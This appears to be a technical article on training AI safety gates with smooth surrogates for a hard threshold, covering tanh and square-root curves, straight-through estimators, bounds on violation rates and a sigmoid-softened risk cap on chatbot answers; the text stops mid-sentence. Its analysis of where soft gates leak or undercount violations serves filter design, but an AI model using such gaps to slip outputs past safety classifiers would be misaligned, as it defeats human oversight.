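# Smooth surrogates for the sign function in safety gates: what gradient training keeps of a hard threshold and what it loses

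## The sign function, the safety gate and the smooth curves that replace it

A safety gate is a rule that allows or blocks an AI system's output depending on which side of a threshold a number falls. The number usually comes from a trained model, and the designer sets a constant threshold. The rule is easy to run but hard to train, because neural networks learn by following slopes and a yes-or-no rule has no slope to follow. Designers therefore train with a smooth curve that resembles the rule, and often restore the hard rule when the system goes into use. How much of the original threshold this preserves depends on the curve and on where in the system the designer puts it.

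### A gate written as a sign function

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple safety gate. The language model Mistral-7B-Instruct writes an answer. A classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful text, then reads the prompt and answer together and returns p_harm, the probability that the exchange is harmful. If p_harm is 0.5 or more, a canned refusal replaces the answer. Otherwise the user sees the answer unchanged. Despite its name, the system's "strict" mode blocks fewer answers than its "mild" mode, because its threshold is 0.8 rather than 0.5.

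Call the number that the classifier computes the score, s, and the threshold t. Let u = s − t, so that a positive u means "too risky". The sign function is

sgn(u) = −1 if u < 0, 0 if u = 0, +1 if u > 0.

The gate blocks when sgn(s − t) is +1 and allows when it is −1. A tie gives 0, which is neither decision, so the gate needs a convention for ties. The filter above blocks them, because it blocks at "0.5 or more". The sign function is constant on each side of zero and jumps by 2 at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate therefore allows an answer that scores 0.499, just as it allows one that scores 0.01, but blocks one that scores 0.501. A gate whose decision depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls is called a hard gate.

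Many filters chain several hard gates. In one arrangement in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), prompts with a harm probability below 0.3 go straight to the language model and prompts at 0.9 or above never reach it. For the scores in between, the model writes a response and the filter releases it only if the response scores below 0.5. The middle range therefore adds another hard threshold rather than softening the existing ones. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* also work in two stages. A low-compute probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses as its measure of harm, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds that turn scores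 into flags.

### Why gradient descent gets no signal

Gradient descent adjusts the weights w of a model, the numbers it learns, so as to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(w), the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves a little way downhill:

w_new = w − γ ∇L(w),

where γ is the step size. If the loss depends on a gate's decision g, the chain rule splits each slope into a product:

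∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂g) · (∂g/∂u) · (∂u/∂w).

The middle factor is the slope of the sign function, which is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself. The product is therefore zero for almost every example, however wrong the decision was. A harmful answer that the gate let through with a score of 0.49 produces the same zero gradient as one it let through with a score of 0.02.

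A hard threshold blocks only some gradients. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, work through a program that chooses between two branches according to whether a number passes a threshold. Gradients reach the computation inside the branch that runs, but not the number compared with the threshold. In a filter, the text that passes can therefore still receive a training signal, but the score that determines the decision receives none. A designer can often avoid training through the gate by training the classifier on labelled examples with a smooth loss and adding the threshold later. The missing gradient becomes a problem when the training objective counts decisions, such as how many harmless answers the filter refused or how often a chatbot broke a limit.

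One can set a single threshold t by trying twenty values and counting the mistakes, but this does not scale to a network's weights. For the well-behaved class of smooth, strongly convex functions with P parameters, Blondel and Roulet put the advantage of the best gradient-based methods over the best gradient-free ones at roughly a factor of P, and a language model has billions of parameters. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that the difficulty of training without gradients drove the early move from artificial neurons with a hard threshold to neurons with an S-shaped response.

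### Two smooth curves

A surrogate is a function with useful slopes that stands in for the hard rule during training. Two common surrogates for sgn(x) are

tanh(nx) and x/√(x² + ε²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and n and ε are positive constants. Both curves rise from near −1 on the far left to near +1 on the far right and pass through 0 at x = 0. At that point tanh(nx) has slope n and x/√(x² + ε²) has slope 1/ε. These slopes set the sharpness of the curve. Around the threshold lies a transition band, the range of scores where the curve is clearly neither −1 nor +1, and it narrows as the sharpness grows. *Smoothed step function* gives the rule for choosing n: to come within δ of ±1 at a distance c from the threshold, set n = arctanh(1 − δ)/c.

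Away from zero, sgn(x) is the slope of |x|, whose graph is a V, so rounding off the point of the V and then taking the slope gives a smooth sign function. The function √(x² + ε²) is one such rounded V, equal to ε at x = 0 and approaching |x| far from zero. Its derivative is the square-root curve x/√(x² + ε²). Likewise, tanh(nx) is the derivative of (1/n) log cosh(nx), another rounded V.

As n grows or ε shrinks, both curves converge to the sign function at every point. This means only that, for any fixed score x, tanh(nx) gets as close to sgn(x) as one likes when n is large enough. (At x = 0, both equal 0 for every n.) For any fixed n, the curve is still far off at some scores near the threshold. For example, tanh(nx) equals one half at x ≈ 0.55/n, where the sign function is already 1. Increasing n moves such scores closer to the threshold but never eliminates them.

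Making either curve sharper also weakens the gradient for scores far from the threshold. The curve rises by 2 in total whatever the value of n or ε, so the area under its slope is always 2, and sharpening concentrates that area near the threshold. In the limit, the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, which leaves gradient descent with the same problem as the original sign function. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, a pair of software libraries for smoothing hard operations, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) include this trade-off in their definition of a surrogate. They require it to recover the hard function as a softness parameter τ goes to zero, and to avoid long stretches of zero slope. Increasing τ improves the gradient but makes the surrogate less faithful to the hard function.

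Much of the literature uses 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. The 0/1 version of the hard rule is the indicator, H(u), which is 1 when the gate blocks and 0 when it allows. The conversion is H(u) = (1 + sgn(u))/2, apart from ties, where the formula gives one half and the filter above counts a block. The usual smooth version of H is the logistic sigmoid,

σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

and since 2σ(u) − 1 = tanh(u/2), it is the hyperbolic tangent moved and rescaled.

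| Rule | −1/+1 form | 0/1 form |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | sgn(u) | H(u) |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(nu) | σ(2nu) |
| Square-root curve | u/√(u² + ε²) | ½ + u/(2√(u² + ε²)) |

A paper that trains with a "sigmoid of temperature τ", σ(u/τ), is therefore using tanh(nu) with n = 1/(2τ).

### Ways of training around the jump

Let c₁ be the loss from blocking a given answer and c₀ the loss from allowing it. For a harmful answer, we might set c₁ = 0 and c₀ = 1. The hard loss is H(u)c₁ + (1 − H(u))c₀, and its slope in u is zero. Let v = 2nu and p = σ(v), so that p is the smooth version of the decision. The slope of p with respect to v is p(1 − p).

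*A smooth curve in both passes.* Training a network alternates a forward pass, which computes outputs and the loss, with a backward pass, which computes slopes. The simplest remedy puts p in place of H(u) in both:

L = p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀, with slope p(1 − p)(c₁ − c₀) in v.

The slope is zero only when the two costs are equal. But the program has to evaluate both branches every time, as Blondel and Roulet point out, because the loss is now a blend of "blocked" and "allowed". The costs can be blended, but a user can't receive 60% of a refusal and 40% of an answer. Paulus and colleagues warn of a similar effect in physics simulators, where softening an operation in the forward pass can produce motions that no real object would make.

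*The straight-through estimator.* This method keeps the hard decision in the forward pass and uses the smooth slope in the backward pass. Paulus and colleagues write it in one line, which for the gate becomes

g = sg(H(u)) + p − sg(p),

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat what is inside as a constant when it computes slopes. In the forward pass the two copies of p cancel and g equals H(u). In the backward pass only the free-standing p has a slope. Bengio and colleagues gave the method its name and credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, while Paulus and colleagues trace it back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons of 1957. The name is ambiguous, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) complains: some papers mean a constant slope of 1 in place of the missing one, and others mean an estimator whose slope comes from a smooth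 probability curve.

With two fixed costs and a single gate, the straight-through gradient equals the smooth curve's gradient. They differ when the decision enters the loss in a more complicated way. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a general explanation: the straight-through estimator is biased, meaning wrong even on average, because the backward pass differentiates a computation that the forward pass never ran. Paulus and colleagues found a case that matters for layered filters, where a filter blocks only if two gates both fire, so its decision is the product g₁g₂. The product rule multiplies the smooth slope of each gate by the hard value of the other. When neither gate fires, both hard values are 0 and the gradient vanishes, so training makes no correction for a harmful answer that got past both gates. Paulus and colleagues fix this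 by applying the straight-through step once, to the whole product.

*A random decision trained by policy gradient.* Let the gate block at random, with probability p. The average cost then changes smoothly with p, although each single draw is still a hard decision. Differentiating the individual draws does not help, as Sornwanee shows, because each of them is flat and an average of zeros is zero. The policy gradient differentiates the probabilities instead. For a random outcome Y with probability p_θ(Y) and cost C(Y),

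∇ E[C(Y)] = E[ C(Y) · ∇ log p_θ(Y) ],

where E stands for the average over draws and θ for the parameters that set the probabilities. For the gate this reduces to a formula that Bengio and colleagues prove to be unbiased: draw h = 1 (block) or h = 0 (allow), observe the cost, and use (h − p) × cost as the slope in v. Take a harmful answer with p = 0.1, c₁ = 0 and c₀ = 1. Nine draws in ten allow it and give −0.1, and one in ten blocks it and gives 0. The average is −0.09, exactly the slope p(1 − p)(c₁ − c₀) of the smooth loss. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so v rises and the gate blocks such answers more often.

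The method needs only the value of the loss, not its slope, so it works even with a filter whose threshold is secret. The randomness can also come from the language model instead of the gate, since the model already picks its words at random. Blondel and Roulet show how to apply the same formula to the probability of a whole sentence. A hard gate can then check the finished answer while the gradient is taken with respect to the word probabilities, so the gate needs no surrogate. The weakness is that single draws vary widely around the average, and Sornwanee cites a long line of work on reducing this variation.

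*A one-sided bound.* A designer can also choose a surrogate that errs in one known direction. The function 2σ(2nu) is at least 1 wherever the gate blocks and positive everywhere else, so

H(u) ≤ 2σ(2nu) for every u.

If the average of the right-hand side over a set of answers is at most 5%, then at most 5% of those answers are over the threshold. The reverse does not follow, and a system can satisfy the hard limit while failing the smooth one. A bound in Blondel and Roulet does the same for a rule with many scores. For scores s₁ to s_M and a constant γ > 0,

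max(s) ≤ γ log(e^(s₁/γ) + … + e^(s_M/γ)) ≤ max(s) + γ log M.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* uses the largest moderation score as its measure of harm. With 13 categories and γ = 0.01, the smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.026. If a response's smooth maximum is below the limit t, its score in every category is therefore also below t, and the rule wrongly fails only some responses whose true maximum is within 0.026 of t. The curves tanh(nu) and u/√(u² + ε²) give no such guarantee as they stand, because they lie above the sign function to the left of the threshold and below it to the right.

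### Four questions for every case

The smooth curve can replace the hard decision throughout training, or it can appear only in the backward pass or only in a penalty term added to the loss. A straight-through estimator uses the curve only in the backward pass, so the hard threshold still decides which answers are blocked during training, and the count of blocked answers is exact.

The deployed system may use the original hard gate, the smooth curve, or no gate at all if the designer used the threshold only to shape the model's behaviour. When the trained and deployed rules differ, the same system has two sets of results. The surrogate gap is the difference between its results under the surrogate and its results under the hard rule.

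The smooth count can be lower or higher than the number of answers the hard gate blocks, depending on where the scores cluster, and training moves the scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the surrogate is σ(10u). If 100 answers all score 0.52, the hard gate blocks all 100, but the smooth count is about 55. If they all score 0.48, the gate blocks none, but the smooth count is about 45.

A hard gate that runs at deployment guarantees that no answer scoring at or above t reaches the user, however the model was trained. Without that gate, a limit on the average of a surrogate doesn't guarantee anything about any single answer. It limits the share of violations only if the surrogate never counts an answer as less of a violation than the hard rule does. All of these guarantees apply only to the classifier's score, so a harmful answer that scores 0.1 still passes a hard gate if t is above 0.1.

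## One threshold trained with each curve, worked in numbers

In this example, a gate's score can be any number, and x is the score minus the threshold, so the gate blocks when x is positive. One designer trains the gate with tanh(nx) at n = 10, and another with x/√(x² + ε²) at ε = 0.1. Both curves have slope 10 at the threshold. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, plotted the two curves with matching slopes at zero and found their shapes quite similar, except that tanh approaches its limits faster. This difference is hard to see on a plot, but it determines how quickly gradient descent can correct a score that starts far on the wrong side of the threshold.

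### Slopes and errors

The derivative of tanh is sech², the square of the hyperbolic secant, which equals 1 − tanh². The chain rule then gives

d/dx tanh(nx) = n·sech²(nx).

For the square-root curve, the quotient rule gives

d/dx [x/√(x² + ε²)] = [(x² + ε²) − x²]/(x² + ε²)^(3/2) = ε²/(x² + ε²)^(3/2).

*Improving Deep Learning by Inverse Square Root Linear Units (ISRLUs)* (2017) gives the same slope in a different scaling. It recommends the curve for hidden layers because a processor computes an inverse square root three to six times faster than a tanh. A gate needs only one value per answer, so the extra speed hardly matters here.

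To the right of the threshold, the sign function is 1 and both curves fall short of it. Since tanh(nx) = (e^(2nx) − 1)/(e^(2nx) + 1), its shortfall is

1 − tanh(nx) = 2/(e^(2nx) + 1) ≈ 2e^(−2nx).

With n = 10, every extra 0.1 of distance divides this by about 7.4. The square-root curve equals 1/√(1 + ε²/x²) for positive x, so once x is well above ε,

1 − x/√(x² + ε²) ≈ ε²/(2x²).

Doubling the distance divides this shortfall by only 4.

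| x | tanh(10x) | its slope | x/√(x² + 0.01) | its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.462 | 7.86 | 0.447 | 7.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.99991 | 0.0018 | 0.981 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000008 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |

The tanh curve is slightly steeper up to x ≈ 0.16. Beyond that point the square-root curve is steeper, by a factor of about 40 at x = 0.5 and about 120,000 at x = 1.

The total error of each curve is the area between it and the sign function:

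2∫₀^∞ (1 − tanh(nx)) dx = 2 ln 2/n ≈ 0.139,

2∫₀^∞ (1 − x/√(x² + ε²)) dx = 2ε = 0.2.

These areas limit the surrogate gap when the scores are well spread out. In the 0/1 form the errors are half as large, and the overcount below the threshold partly offsets the undercount above it. If any stretch of scores of length ℓ contains at most a share ρℓ of the answers, the smooth share of blocked answers differs from the true share by at most ρ ln 2/(2n) for tanh and ρε/2 for the square-root curve. For answers spread evenly over two units of score, ρ is 0.5 and the limits are 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (Cao and Zavala, 2020) makes a similar assumption to bound the error of a sigmoid surrogate in optimisation problems that cap the probability of breaking a limit. Without such an assumption, the scores can bunch just above the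 threshold and the gap can be much larger.

One can also think of each curve as a hard gate with a noisy score. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) proves that tanh is the average of the sign function when logistic noise is added to the input. For n = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The value 0.462 at x = 0.05 means a hard gate with this noise would block 73% of the time and allow 27%. The square-root curve corresponds to noise with density ε²/(2(x² + ε²)^(3/2)), a rescaled Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This noise has infinite variance and produces large values far more often. It pushes a score of x = 1 below the threshold about once in 400 draws, compared with about once in 485 million for logistic noise.

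### How long a wrong score takes to reach the threshold

Suppose that a harmful answer scores d below the threshold and training pushes its score uphill along the surrogate f. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the score moves at a speed equal to the slope. The climb from −d to 0 takes a time

T = ∫₀^d dx/f′(x),

where a slope of 1 moves the score by 1 per unit of time. For tanh the integrand is cosh²(nx)/n, and so

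T = d/(2n) + sinh(2nd)/(4n²).

For the square-root curve the integrand is (x² + ε²)^(3/2)/ε², and so

T = d(2d² + 5ε²)√(d² + ε²)/(8ε²) + (3ε²/8)·arsinh(d/ε).

When d is much larger than ε, this is about d⁴/(4ε²).

| Starting distance d | Time with tanh(10x) | Time with x/√(x² + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| 0.5 | 27.6 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 606,000 | 25.8 |

Close to the threshold, the two curves take about the same time. Moving the starting point from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the tanh time by about 22,000 and the square-root time by about 15. Making the curves sharper has a similar effect. At d = 0.5, doubling n to 20 raises the tanh time from 27.6 to about 152,000, while halving ε to 0.05 raises the square-root time from 1.76 to 6.4.

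In a real network, a score changes only when the weights change, and training on other answers changes the same weights. Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, which speeds up training when all the gradients are small. This helps little when one batch contains answers both near the threshold and far from it. With tanh, the slope at x = −0.05 is about 95 million times the slope at x = −1, so the nearer answer determines almost all of the update.

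Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed hidden units saturating, or getting stuck on the flat part of a curve. When they trained image classifiers with the logistic sigmoid in every hidden layer, the top hidden layer saturated near 0 almost at once. It began to recover around epoch 100 in networks with four hidden layers but never recovered in networks with five. Glorot and Bengio also tried the softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which approaches its limits slowly, as the square-root curve does. At the end of training, many softsign units had values between 0.6 and 0.8 in magnitude, where the gradient still flows, while the tanh units were mostly at the extremes or near zero.

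The choice of curve can matter much less inside a network. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used various curves in place of normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal numbers on a steady scale. An image classifier reached 82.5% accuracy with tanh and 82.2% with the square-root curve. But each curve had a trainable multiplier on its input, so training could rescale values that had drifted onto the flat part. A gate with a fixed n has no such adjustment. Training failed once Chen and colleagues flattened a curve to exactly zero for a distance of 3 on either side of its centre.

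#### Rounding and random decisions

On a computer, the tanh time at d = 1 can be infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10x) rounds to 1 or −1 once |x| exceeds about 0.90. Software usually computes the slope as n(1 − tanh²), which is then exactly zero, so a score that starts at −1 never moves. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the rounding starts at |x| of about 0.35. The square-root curve rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic only when |x| reaches about 410.

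*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes the same kind of failure, which it calls Softmax Collapse, in small networks that learn modular addition. The softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. When the correct answer's score is far above the others, rounding makes the loss exactly zero, and the gradient for the correct answer becomes zero too. The networks had begun to answer new problems correctly, but they stopped improving as more training examples lost their gradient. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) tested an earlier remedy and found that the correct answer's lead over the other scores still stalled near 18. For two options, the softmax is σ(2nx), where 2nx is the lead, so a lead of 18 corresponds to x = 0.9 on the gate here.

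A gate that decides at random has the same problem. Its average policy gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p, the probability of blocking, is about two in a billion at x = −1. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a decision problem in which the preference for the best action keeps falling early in training. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) proposes a deliberately biased update that stays large in saturated regions, so the policy can leave them sooner.

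#### Two ways to keep the gradient alive

If every answer has a label, the designer can take the logarithm of the smooth decision. For an answer that the gate should block, the loss −log σ(2nx) has a slope whose size stays near 2n however far the score lies below the threshold. The climb then takes

T = d/(2n) + (1 − e^(−2nd))/(4n²),

which is about 0.05 at d = 1, compared with 606,000 for plain tanh. Glorot and Bengio likewise found that a logarithmic loss worked much better than a squared error and left fewer plateaus. The price is that the loss no longer counts mistakes. A missed answer at x = −1 adds about 20 to the loss, although it is only one mistake.

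The other option is a blunter curve. How blunt it should be depends on the spread of the scores. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains this for networks whose units fire when a voltage passes a threshold, using a rectangular surrogate slope of width γ and height 1/γ. If the rectangle is much wider than the spread of the voltages, even units far from the threshold get a gradient, and if it is much narrower, most units get none. Dividing the voltage by the threshold makes the width relative to the threshold, but the chain rule then divides the gradient by the threshold too, which inflates the gradient when the threshold is small and suppresses it when the threshold is large. The effect of n also depends on the spread, so n = 10 makes a sharp gate for scores that range over several units but a very blunt one for scores that differ by a few hundredths.

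### What no continuous curve can do

Sharpening a curve narrows the region where it is wrong but does not reduce its largest error. Let f be any continuous function and let a = f(0). If a ≤ 0, then f(x) is close to a at scores just above the threshold, where the sign function is 1, so the error gets arbitrarily close to 1 − a, which is at least 1. If a > 0, the same argument just below the threshold gives an error close to 1 + a. The largest error (strictly, the supremum) is therefore at least 1 for every continuous curve. It is exactly 1 for both tanh(nx) and the square-root curve, for all n and ε.

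The slope also sets a minimum width for the transition band. Suppose a gate's slope never exceeds L, and that it has the value −1 at score a and +1 at score b. It rises by 2 between them, so 2 ≤ L(b − a), and

b − a ≥ 2/L.

With L = 10, the band is at least 0.2 wide. A straight ramp from −1 at x = −0.1 to +1 at x = 0.1 has this width, but its slope is zero everywhere else, so a score that starts outside the ramp never moves. The two smooth curves never reach ±1, so their bands are measured between the values −0.99 and 0.99, which gives a width of about 0.53 for tanh and 1.40 for the square-root curve. All three curves have slope 10 at the threshold and rise by 2 in total, so keeping any slope far from the threshold widens the band.

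Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, used a similar continuity argument to conclude that no physical device can turn a continuously varying input into a discrete decision within a fixed time. The principle is named after a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and let A_t(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) varies continuously with x, it must also take every value in between, so at any time t, however late, there is a range of starting positions from which the donkey has not reached either bale. Lamport's modern example is a driver at a railway crossing who must decide whether to cross before a train. For some range of arrival times, the car is on the track when the train comes.

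People often try to get around the principle by adding a third option, such as stopping whenever the choice is unclear, but the driver then has to decide whether it is unclear, and that decision has its own borderline. People also often appeal to noise, since tiny vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge. Lamport replies that noise prevents anyone from balancing the ball on purpose but is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

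According to Lamport, the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. The range of inputs that leave it undecided shrinks but doesn't disappear. The transition band behaves the same way as n grows.

The principle does not normally apply to a gate in software. Lamport points out that a computer usually tests memory cells whose voltages already lie in one of two separate ranges. Comparing 0.499 with 0.5 then only involves stored digits, so it takes no longer than any other comparison. The principle does apply when a computer converts a continuous signal into digits, as with video input. A surrogate avoids the problem because it does not make a discrete decision. It returns a value in a fixed time, but for some scores that value lies between "allow" and "block".

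In a related result, *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a continuous input filter for a language model cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe inputs unchanged. The theorem does not apply to discontinuous filters.

### Where the soft value is safe to use

The simplest safe use is to train with the smooth curve and put the sign function back afterwards. Both curves are negative for negative x, zero at zero and positive for positive x, so

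sgn(tanh(nx)) = sgn(x/√(x² + ε²)) = sgn(x) for every x.

Given the same scores, the restored gate makes exactly the decisions the original hard gate would have made, including those in the transition band. Neither the sharpness nor the leak in the tail of the square-root curve affects this. The scores themselves may differ, because training with a surrogate can produce a different model than enforcing the threshold another way would.

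The cut has to stay at the soft value for x = 0, which is one half in the 0/1 form. If an engineer treats the soft value as a measure of confidence and blocks only when it reaches 0.9, the threshold moves up to x ≈ 0.11 with tanh and x ≈ 0.13 with the square-root curve. Scores between 0 and the new threshold then pass, although the original rule would have blocked them.

#### Using the soft value as a weight

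A designer can also leave the smooth curve in place and multiply the gated quantity by 1 − p, where p is the soft blocking value. This works for quantities that can be scaled, such as a motor command or a signal inside a network. The hard gate would remove the whole quantity whenever x is positive, but the smooth gate lets a fraction through:

| x | Share that passes with tanh | Share that passes with the square-root curve |
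|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.97% |
| 1 | 0.0000002% | 0.25% |

Both curves leak heavily near the threshold. Far from it, only the square-root curve leaks a noticeable amount, because it has not yet flattened out, which is also why it still gives a useful gradient there. A leak of 0.25% may be negligible for a single small command, but about 400 such leaks add up to one full output that should have been blocked, and 0.25% of a very large command can itself be too much. Both curves also weaken outputs that the hard gate would pass in full. At x = −0.05, tanh removes 27% of such an output.

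The square-root curve has the advantage if a hard gate runs at deployment, because it can correct scores far from the threshold and its leak in the tail does no direct harm. If the soft value itself is used at deployment, tanh has the advantage of leaking far less away from the threshold, but training with it may never move an answer that starts far on the wrong side.

#### Limiting an average of soft values

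Suppose a rule allows at most 10% of answers to cross the threshold. The designer can't differentiate the true count, so training limits the average of σ(2nx) to 10% instead. With n = 10, consider 100 answers, of which 18 score x = 0.01 and 82 score x = −0.5. Each of the 18 has a soft value of σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, for a total of 9.90. The other 82 together add less than 0.004. The average is therefore 9.9%, which meets the 10% limit even though 18% of the answers cross the threshold.

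The same thing happens with a sharper curve, n = 100, when the 18 answers score x = 0.001. Training can also create this pattern, because lowering a violating answer's score from x = 0.5 to x = 0.01 cuts its soft count by 0.45 but leaves the true count unchanged. Once the average is below the limit, the limit no longer pushes the score down. Fairness limits that compare rates of soft decisions can miscount in the same way.

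With the square-root curve, answers far below the threshold can also cause the miscount. The 18 answers again contribute about 9.90. If the other 82 score x = −1, they add 0.20, and the total of 10.10 exceeds the limit. At that score, 1,000 acceptable answers count as about 2.5 violations, so a large number of them can use up much of a strict limit.

The undercount has a ceiling, though. A blocked answer has a p of at least one half on either curve, so the one-sided bound H ≤ 2p holds for both, and averaging it over the answers gives

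true violation rate ≤ 2 × (average soft value).

A 10% limit on the soft average therefore guarantees a true rate of at most 20%, and the example with 18 violations comes close to that. To guarantee 10%, the designer sets the soft limit at 5%. This works at any sharpness and for any arrangement of the scores. With the sigmoid, the bound is a special case of a lemma by Cao and Zavala, whose surrogate is

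(1 + μ)/(μ + e^(−τx)),

where μ and τ are positive constants. Setting μ = 1 and τ = 2n gives 2σ(2nx), which is twice the soft value.

The halved limit rejects some systems that obey the rule. Six answers in 100 at x = 0.5 have a soft average of about 6% and fail the 5% limit, although the rule allows ten violations. A larger μ reduces this overcount. With μ = 10 and τ = 20, an answer far above the threshold counts as 1.1 violations instead of 2. In exchange, an allowed answer at x = −0.05 counts as 0.86 of a violation instead of 0.54. Cao and Zavala also propose a variant,

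max(0, 2(1 + μ)/(μ + e^(−τx)) − 1),

which is exactly zero once x falls below −log(2 + μ)/τ, so answers well below the threshold no longer use up any of the limit. The variant converges to the exact count as its constants grow, but the optimisation becomes numerically unstable on the way. They therefore solve a series of problems with increasingly accurate surrogates, much as some designers sharpen a curve gradually during training.

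These sigmoid bounds still flatten out for the worst violations, where a correction matters most. The function max(0, 1 + x/c), with c > 0, avoids this because its slope stays at 1/c however far x lies above the threshold. It is also at least 1 wherever the gate blocks. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting limit, with the best choice of c, as the least conservative of the convex approximations (those whose slope never decreases as x rises), but often quite conservative in practice. For a 10% limit on 100 answers, it requires the ten highest scores to average no more than the threshold. Ten answers at x = 0.01 therefore fail, although they satisfy the original rule. A single answer at x = 1 is acceptable only if the next nine average about −0.11 or lower.

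## A risk cap on chatbot answers and its sigmoid version

A limit on an average can also apply to a single question if a system draws its reply at random from several possible answers. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) limits a chatbot's risk this way, then softens the limit with a sigmoid. The method works from the chatbot's outputs, whereas some gates switch on a refusal mechanism inside the model. The sigmoid is meant to make the choice of answer less abrupt near the limit. It isn't there to supply a training gradient, because the method trains nothing.

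### Choosing a mixture of answers

Each user question comes with a short list of candidate answers, including a safe fallback such as a refusal. For example, when a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home, the candidates are a recipe for making toxic gas from household cleaners, a refusal, and a suggestion to mix baking soda with vinegar. For each candidate, a language model answers two yes-or-no questions, whether the answer is helpful and whether it is harmful. The helpfulness score h and the risk score s are the natural logarithms of the model's probability of "yes" to the first and second question, respectively.

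Nguyen and Tran-Thanh measure both scores against the fallback:

M_i = h_i − h_fallback, Δ_i = s_i − s_fallback.

The fallback has M = 0 and Δ = 0. Because the scores are logarithms, an extra risk of Δ = 1 means the answer's probability of harm is e ≈ 2.7 times the fallback's.

The method assigns each candidate a probability π_i and solves

maximise Σ π_i M_i subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T,

where T is the risk cap. This is a linear program, since the objective and the limit are both weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, and standard software solves it quickly. If no mixture meets the cap, the system returns the fallback.

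Take a case with these three candidates and T = 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness M | Extra risk Δ | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Cautious answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Detailed answer | 3 | 4 | 55% |

The best mixture gives the cautious answer with probability 6/7 and the detailed one with probability 1/7. Its average helpfulness is about 1.29 and its average extra risk is exactly 1.

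The risk scores are estimates, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove a robustness theorem for the case where every score is within ε of its true value. Each Δ_i is the difference of two scores, so it is off by at most 2ε, and so is any weighted average of the Δ_i. A mixture that satisfies the tighter cap T − 2ε on the estimated scores therefore satisfies the original cap T on the true scores.

The theorem depends on the worst error among the candidates, and errors on a logarithmic scale can be large. If the model gives a 1% probability of harm to an answer that should get nearly 100%, the score is off by 4.6. The designer would then have to lower T by 9.2, which would usually rule out every answer.

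### Why soften the cap

In the example, the best mixture has an average risk of exactly T. This happens whenever the most helpful answer is too risky to give on its own. If the average risk were below T, the system could move a little probability to that answer and be more helpful without exceeding the cap.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue that choices on this boundary are fragile. Suppose the list also contains a fourth answer with M = 1.28 and Δ = 1. Giving it every time is slightly worse than the mixture above, which has a helpfulness of 1.286. If its score rises by 0.01 to 1.29, the program switches to it completely, replacing the reply that most users got before.

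This flip matters little, since both choices obey the cap and are almost equally helpful. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also warn that a tiny cut in T can make the chosen mixture inadmissible and leave only the fallback. But when T is positive, moving a little probability to the fallback brings the mixture back under the cap. The case for softening is therefore weaker than the propositions suggest.

### The sigmoid penalty

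To soften the cap, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh first rewrite it as a penalty. Let M(π) be the average helpfulness of a mixture and R(π) its average extra risk. The rewritten problem is

max over π, min over μ of M(π) − μ(R(π) − T), with 0 ≤ μ ≤ β.

The inner minimum is at the multiplier μ that gives the mixture its lowest score. Below the cap, R − T is negative, so the minimum is at μ = 0 and there is no penalty. Above the cap, it is at μ = β and the penalty is β(R − T). This linear penalty enforces the cap as long as no change of mixture adds more than β units of helpfulness per unit of added risk. In the example, moving from the cautious answer to the detailed one adds only 0.57 units of helpfulness per unit of risk, so β = 10 is more than enough. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also use a multiplier to enforce a limit on expected cost while a model generates its answer. Limits on average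 cost are common in training from human feedback.

The soft version replaces R − T with a sigmoid:

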